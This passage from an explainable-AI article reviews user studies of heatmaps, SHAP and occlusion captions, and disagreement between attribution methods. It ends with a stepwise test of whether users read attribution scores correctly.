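People using the concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and their written answers suggest why. Across the study, 38 participants expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and spine, not the whole animal. Another pointed out that a highlighted animal could indicate its colour, shape or rotation. These objections are reasonable because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlight cannot separate them.

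Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but made them worse at judging the background. The background changed slightly in the altered images, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 that the change was too small to matter.

Whether those 12 were wrong depends on what "relevant" means. Sixt and colleagues counted the block shape as relevant but not the background, because the background's effects had no consistent direction. Yet changing the background reversed the network's answer nearly as often as changing the block shape. A participant could defensibly take "relevant" to mean "can change the answer", but the researchers marked that reading as an error.

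### Fully correct heatmaps that people misread

A more recent experiment removed the method's errors altogether. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 participants curves of 200 time steps, each containing a 30-step peak or valley hidden among random movements of similar size. A simulated AI put peaks in class A and valleys in class B. The researchers either placed the heatmap on the right 30 steps or shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with them. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

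| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The effect of reducing overlap from 100% to 85% was not statistically conclusive, and reducing it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. A benchmark that ranks one method above another for a small gain in overlap may therefore be measuring a difference that readers would not notice.

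The results with perfect heatmaps are more troubling. Some participants predicted almost every answer, while others stayed close to chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people in this group named peaks or valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as a trend or the position of the highlight, and 6 named no pattern. These mistakes can't be due to a trained model or an attribution method, since neither was used. Some of the wrong predictions may have come from curves where random movements masked the peak, but that can't explain why so many people described the wrong kind of pattern.

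People's opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), people predicted a detector's answers 13% less accurately after seeing LIME explanations than before, yet they rated LIME the most useful of three methods. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying the same contribution values for biased loan models, and found that people tended to trust the model less with displays they understood better. Lower trust was probably the right response to a biased model, so a designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would have made the wrong choice.

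### How wording changes the reading

Users see a caption as well as a number. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained the predictions of QCancer, a British tool that estimates cancer risk, to members of the public and medical students. They used SHAP and occlusion with the same healthy reference patient. The occlusion caption described each percentage as the change in risk if that one feature returned to its reference value. The SHAP caption described its percentages as an "indicative importance only", aggregated over combinations of the other features.

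Participants found occlusion easier to understand than SHAP and trusted it more, but much of this preference was for text. A written version of the occlusion scores did better than the SHAP chart, while a chart of the occlusion scores had no clear advantage.

Even with the clearer caption, users may wrongly assume that the scores add up to the predicted risk. One fictional patient had a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the written explanation, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%, while body mass index lowered it by 2.2%. Each number is correct for removing that factor alone, but together they come to about 108%, more than three times the predicted risk. The same double counting gave our function scores of (2, 6, 6) for an output of 8. SHAP scores would add up to the difference from the reference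 patient's risk, but none of them would show how the risk would change if the patient stopped smoking.

### Whether to show users a disagreement

Colin et al., Sixt et al. and Baer et al. gave each participant only one kind of explanation, so their results don't show how people handle conflicting explanations. Most of the practitioners Krishna et al. questioned relied on habit or had no method for handling such conflicts. Researchers have proposed three responses.

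Some researchers treat disagreement as a defect and try to remove it, as Jukić and colleagues did through training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a reason to do so when inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. They prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order of a collinear pair is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. Showing users a single arbitrary order would mislead them, but this problem does not arise on clean data with independent inputs.

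Averaging scores is only safe if they measure the same quantity. Averaging contributions over several references, as interventional SHAP does, still gives a contribution. But averaging the gradient (2, 3, 2) with the integrated gradients (0, 2, 3) gives (1, 2.5, 2.5), which mixes rates with amounts, so users can't use it to answer any question they might have.

A second view is that disagreement between explanation methods is information about the model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The tool also shows how many of the forest's if-then rules involve each range of an input's values. Users look for places where these conflict and compare them with what they know about the subject.

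On the German loan data, all the methods linked long loans to bad credit risk. In TreeSHAP and LIME, age raised the risk for the youngest applicants and lowered it for several older groups, while in KernelSHAP its effect was close to zero except for the youngest. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that the effect of age is weaker or depends more on the method. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the difference between them may come from sampling or from how they fill in absent inputs, rather than from anything about applicants' ages. For other instalment plans, the three methods agreed with each other but not with the rules. This disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a rule count measures how often the forest splits on an input, and the researchers warn that a frequently used split may have little effect on predictions.

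Three experts tried the tool on weather data. All agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". The other two were unsure. The weather specialist, who had no background in explanation methods, found it hardest to connect the rules with the scores. The test was too small to show that seeing a conflict improves decisions, but it suggests that users need help finding the cause of a conflict.

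The third response is to match the method to the user's question. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) object to the idea of one ideal method that passes every test. They propose a standard summary of each method that covers ten attributes, such as whether it gives the same result every time, how much its results depend on its settings, and whether it responds to changes in the model.

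Eight of the nine people interviewed had used explanation methods, and had chosen them largely for their popularity. The interviewees wanted incompatible things. A computational biologist wanted few highlighted inputs because colleagues had to check each one in long protein sequences. A developer of explanation methods wanted to see every input that affected the prediction, to avoid missing any that the model should not be using. A radiologist was right to worry about the methods' settings. If black pixels indicate a fracture on an X-ray, integrated gradients with a black reference gives those pixels a score of zero.

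The cards make such choices easier to discuss, but none of the ten attributes covers what quantity the score measures. Two methods could have similar cards even though one reports a rate of change and the other a contribution. Even when a method matches the question, its scores can still contain computation errors.

### Testing a reading before showing it to anyone

Clean data make it possible to test a reading before any user relies on it:

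1. Write the user's question as a prediction that running the model can check, such as "Would a small increase in this input raise the output?"
2. For each method, write down what the score would look like if the user's expectation held. Here, a positive score should mean yes and a negative score no.
3. Apply that rule to every case in a clean dataset, and compare its answers with the model's behaviour and with guessing.
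4. If the rule works, give people the scores and ask them to make the same predictions. Include one group that sees no explanation and another that sees scores made without the model.

We can run the third step by hand. Suppose each input of f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ is −1 or 1, which gives eight cases and 24 scores per method, and use zero as the reference. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give x₁ a score with the same sign as its value, but raising x₁ always raises the output, so the rule is right only when x₁ is 1. For x₂, the score has the sign of x₂x₃ and the slope has the sign of x₃, so the rule is right only when x₂ is 1. Likewise, it is right for x₃ only when x₃ is 1. The rule is therefore right for 12 of the 24 scores from each of these methods, no better than guessing, but for all 24 from the gradient.

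If the user were asking "Would setting this input to zero lower the output?", the result would be reversed. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would be right all 24 times, and the sign of the gradient only 12 times. The test data should also cover the values that users will encounter, because every method would have passed both tests if all the inputs had been positive.

The fourth step distinguishes errors caused by a bad rule for reading the scores from errors caused by users misreading them. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants could have answered correctly for most curves by looking for a peak or a valley in the highlighted region, but many never discovered that rule. It would be sensible to test a caption that states the rule before looking for a more faithful heatmap.
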